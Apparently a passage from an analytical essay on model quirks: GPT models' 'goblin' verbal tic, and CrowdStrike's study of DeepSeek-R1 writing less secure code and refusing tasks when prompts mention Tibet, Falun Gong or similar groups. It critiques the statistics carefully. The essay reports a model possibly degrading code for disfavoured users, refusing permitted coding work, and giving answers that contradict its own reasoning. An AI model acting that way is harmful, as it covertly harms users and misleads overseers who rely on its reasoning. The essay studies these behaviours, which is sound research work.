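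| GPT-5.2 | goblin 8, gumption 1, grin 1 | gumption 3, galleon 3, green 2, gallon 1, grin 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | goblin 3, gumption 3, four other words 1 each | glean 5, gumption 2, three other words 1 each |
| GPT-5.5 | garden 9, green 1 | gumption 7, garden 3 |

GPT-5.2 gave "goblin" as eight of its ten original answers and none of its ten new ones, a drop that is very unlikely to be chance. Six of the new answers were words it hadn't given before. Only two of the original answers were something other than "goblin", which is too few to tell whether the new answers depart from the conditional target.

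GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin", so the Codex prompt had no such answers to remove, but as a side effect it still moved most of the model's answers from "garden" to "gumption". When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. The prompt contains many other instructions, including some about tone, so the sentence about creatures may not have contributed to either change.

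When asked to name a creature starting with "g", GPT-5.4 said "goblin" in three of ten answers with the Codex prompt and in none of ten without it, the opposite of the expected effect. A difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in five. The question also told the model to ignore its system prompt, and a creature was plainly relevant to the question.

The author found almost no mentions of goblins in open-ended conversation and at first took this as evidence against a training artefact. OpenAI published its account soon afterwards. Ten answers without a goblin are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The test also used a high reasoning setting, at which Arena had apparently seen fewer goblins.

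OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines that mention goblins, so anyone can run a better experiment by giving the same programming tasks to both versions and counting the mentions of creatures and of whatever replaces them. If one answer in a hundred mentions a creature, a thousand answers from each version would be enough to detect the mentions disappearing, but not falling by half.

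Evidence from other verbal tics suggests that replacements can closely resemble what they replace. Graphite, a marketing firm, had recent models rewrite 10,000 articles from before ChatGPT, working from summaries, and compared the wording. Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 uses 99% fewer long dashes than Opus 5. It has also dropped the pattern "it's not X, it's Y", but now writes "it's more than an X, it's a Y". Graphite's head of AI says that the total number of tics stays about the same. The new pattern seems to be a close substitute that took up the old one's probability. The steady total is weaker evidence of substitution, because the two versions differ in many ways and the new tics may be unrelated to the removal of the old ones.

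### Insecure code for politically sensitive users

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with publicly downloadable weights, in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether irrelevant political details affect the programs the model writes. CrowdStrike has an interest in alarming results because it sells security products, which it advertises on the same page as the study.

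The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks that called for secure code. They combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, which said that the model was writing code, for example, "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored the security of every answer from 1 to 5.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of its answers when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, and in 19% when the prompt gave no such details. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the 19% baseline. The absolute increase is about 8 percentage points.

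Each version of the prompt had only 250 answers, so the difference is little more than two standard errors. This would be reasonable evidence if Tibet had been the only case tested, but it was one of 120. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives no such figure for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but nobody can check this without the full results.

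An earlier Washington Post story, apparently about the same tests, gives a figure that the study omits. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, 22.8% of answers were flawed when the request mentioned an industrial control system but no place or group. Nearly half of the rise to 27.2% therefore had nothing to do with Tibet, and the remaining 4.4 points are only slightly more than one standard error.

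The most striking figure in that story, 42.1% for the Islamic State, needs a different correction. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for that group. The two percentages add up to more than 100%, so 42.1% must be the flawed share of only the answers that contained code. The table is based on the assumption that the refusal rate was the same for industrial control systems as for other tasks.

| Industrial control system for | Refusals per 100 requests | Flawed code | Sound code |
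|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 0 | 23 | 77 |
| Tibet | 0 | 27 | 73 |
| The Islamic State | 61 | 16 | 23 |

The model produced flawed code less often for the Islamic State, but flawed code made up a larger share of the code it wrote because sound code declined by a greater proportion. The model may have written worse code for the group, or it may have refused mainly the tasks it would otherwise have done well. Comparing the same tasks with and without the group's name would distinguish between these explanations.

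The scoring adds some uncertainty. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 91% of 85 answers, but CrowdStrike doesn't report whether it did equally well on answers with and without the political terms. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that wording can sway such judges. With neutral wording, Llama 4 flagged 91% of both the vulnerable and the safe C and C++ samples, but with one kind of positive framing it flagged 54% of the vulnerable samples and 57% of the safe ones. CrowdStrike's judge was much more accurate than that, but program text often mentions the client, so removing the names before scoring would be sensible.

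### Refusals after a complete plan

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote it. The written reasoning before these refusals usually contained a detailed plan, often with pieces of code. It sometimes included a remark that the group was sensitive, followed by a decision to focus on the technical side. The answer after this reasoning was a one-sentence apology.

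The reasoning included a plan for the code, so a researcher who read only the reasoning would have expected a program. Once the reasoning ended, however, nearly all of the probability went to a refusal. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) describes similar behavior on the topics of Chinese history and politics, where the model tended to override its reasoning with ready-made answers.

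CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without an outside filter and concluded that the refusals come from the weights. That seems right for its own tests, though how a company runs the model may also matter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the answers from the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The questions were political, so they don't rule out that the hosted version writes worse code for Tibet.

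### Explanations for the insecure code

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train its model to write insecure code on purpose. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike conjectures that training to meet this rule taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association made its behaviour worse in general, including its code. This would be the reverse of what happened in the experiments by He and colleagues, where training on insecure code led to harmful answers on other subjects.

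If the conjecture is right, the insecure code is a side effect of suppressing unwelcome political answers. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it lacks the information to settle the question. It reports that a smaller Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed even stronger biases. That fits a learned association passing from one model to another through the first model's answers, as the goblins did, but it doesn't show where the association came from.

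The Washington Post's extract lists other possible explanations from CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and outside experts. DeepSeek may be sabotaging the code under government orders. The training data may contain worse programs from regions such as Tibet. The model may also infer, without special training, that it should give flawed code to a group described as rebellious. A Slashdot commenter proposes instead that any irrelevant detail distracts the model, and suggests the Monty Python film crew as a comparison. The rise in flawed code for industrial control systems without a political term gives this explanation some support.

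CrowdStrike's data could test the idea of distraction, because its list of prompts included car makers, drug companies and environmental groups, but the study doesn't publish the figures for them. If mentioning these groups raised the share of flawed code as much as mentioning Tibet did, politics would explain little of the increase.

Telling the other explanations apart requires access to the model's internals, which its public weights allow. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a feature in DeepSeek-R1 associated with support for Chinese government positions, and strengthened and weakened it while the model answered 30 political questions. Researchers could weaken the same feature while the model writes code for Tibet, much as others have weakened models' representations of being tested. If this made the code more secure and a random vector of the same length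 did not, CrowdStrike's conjecture would have its first direct support.
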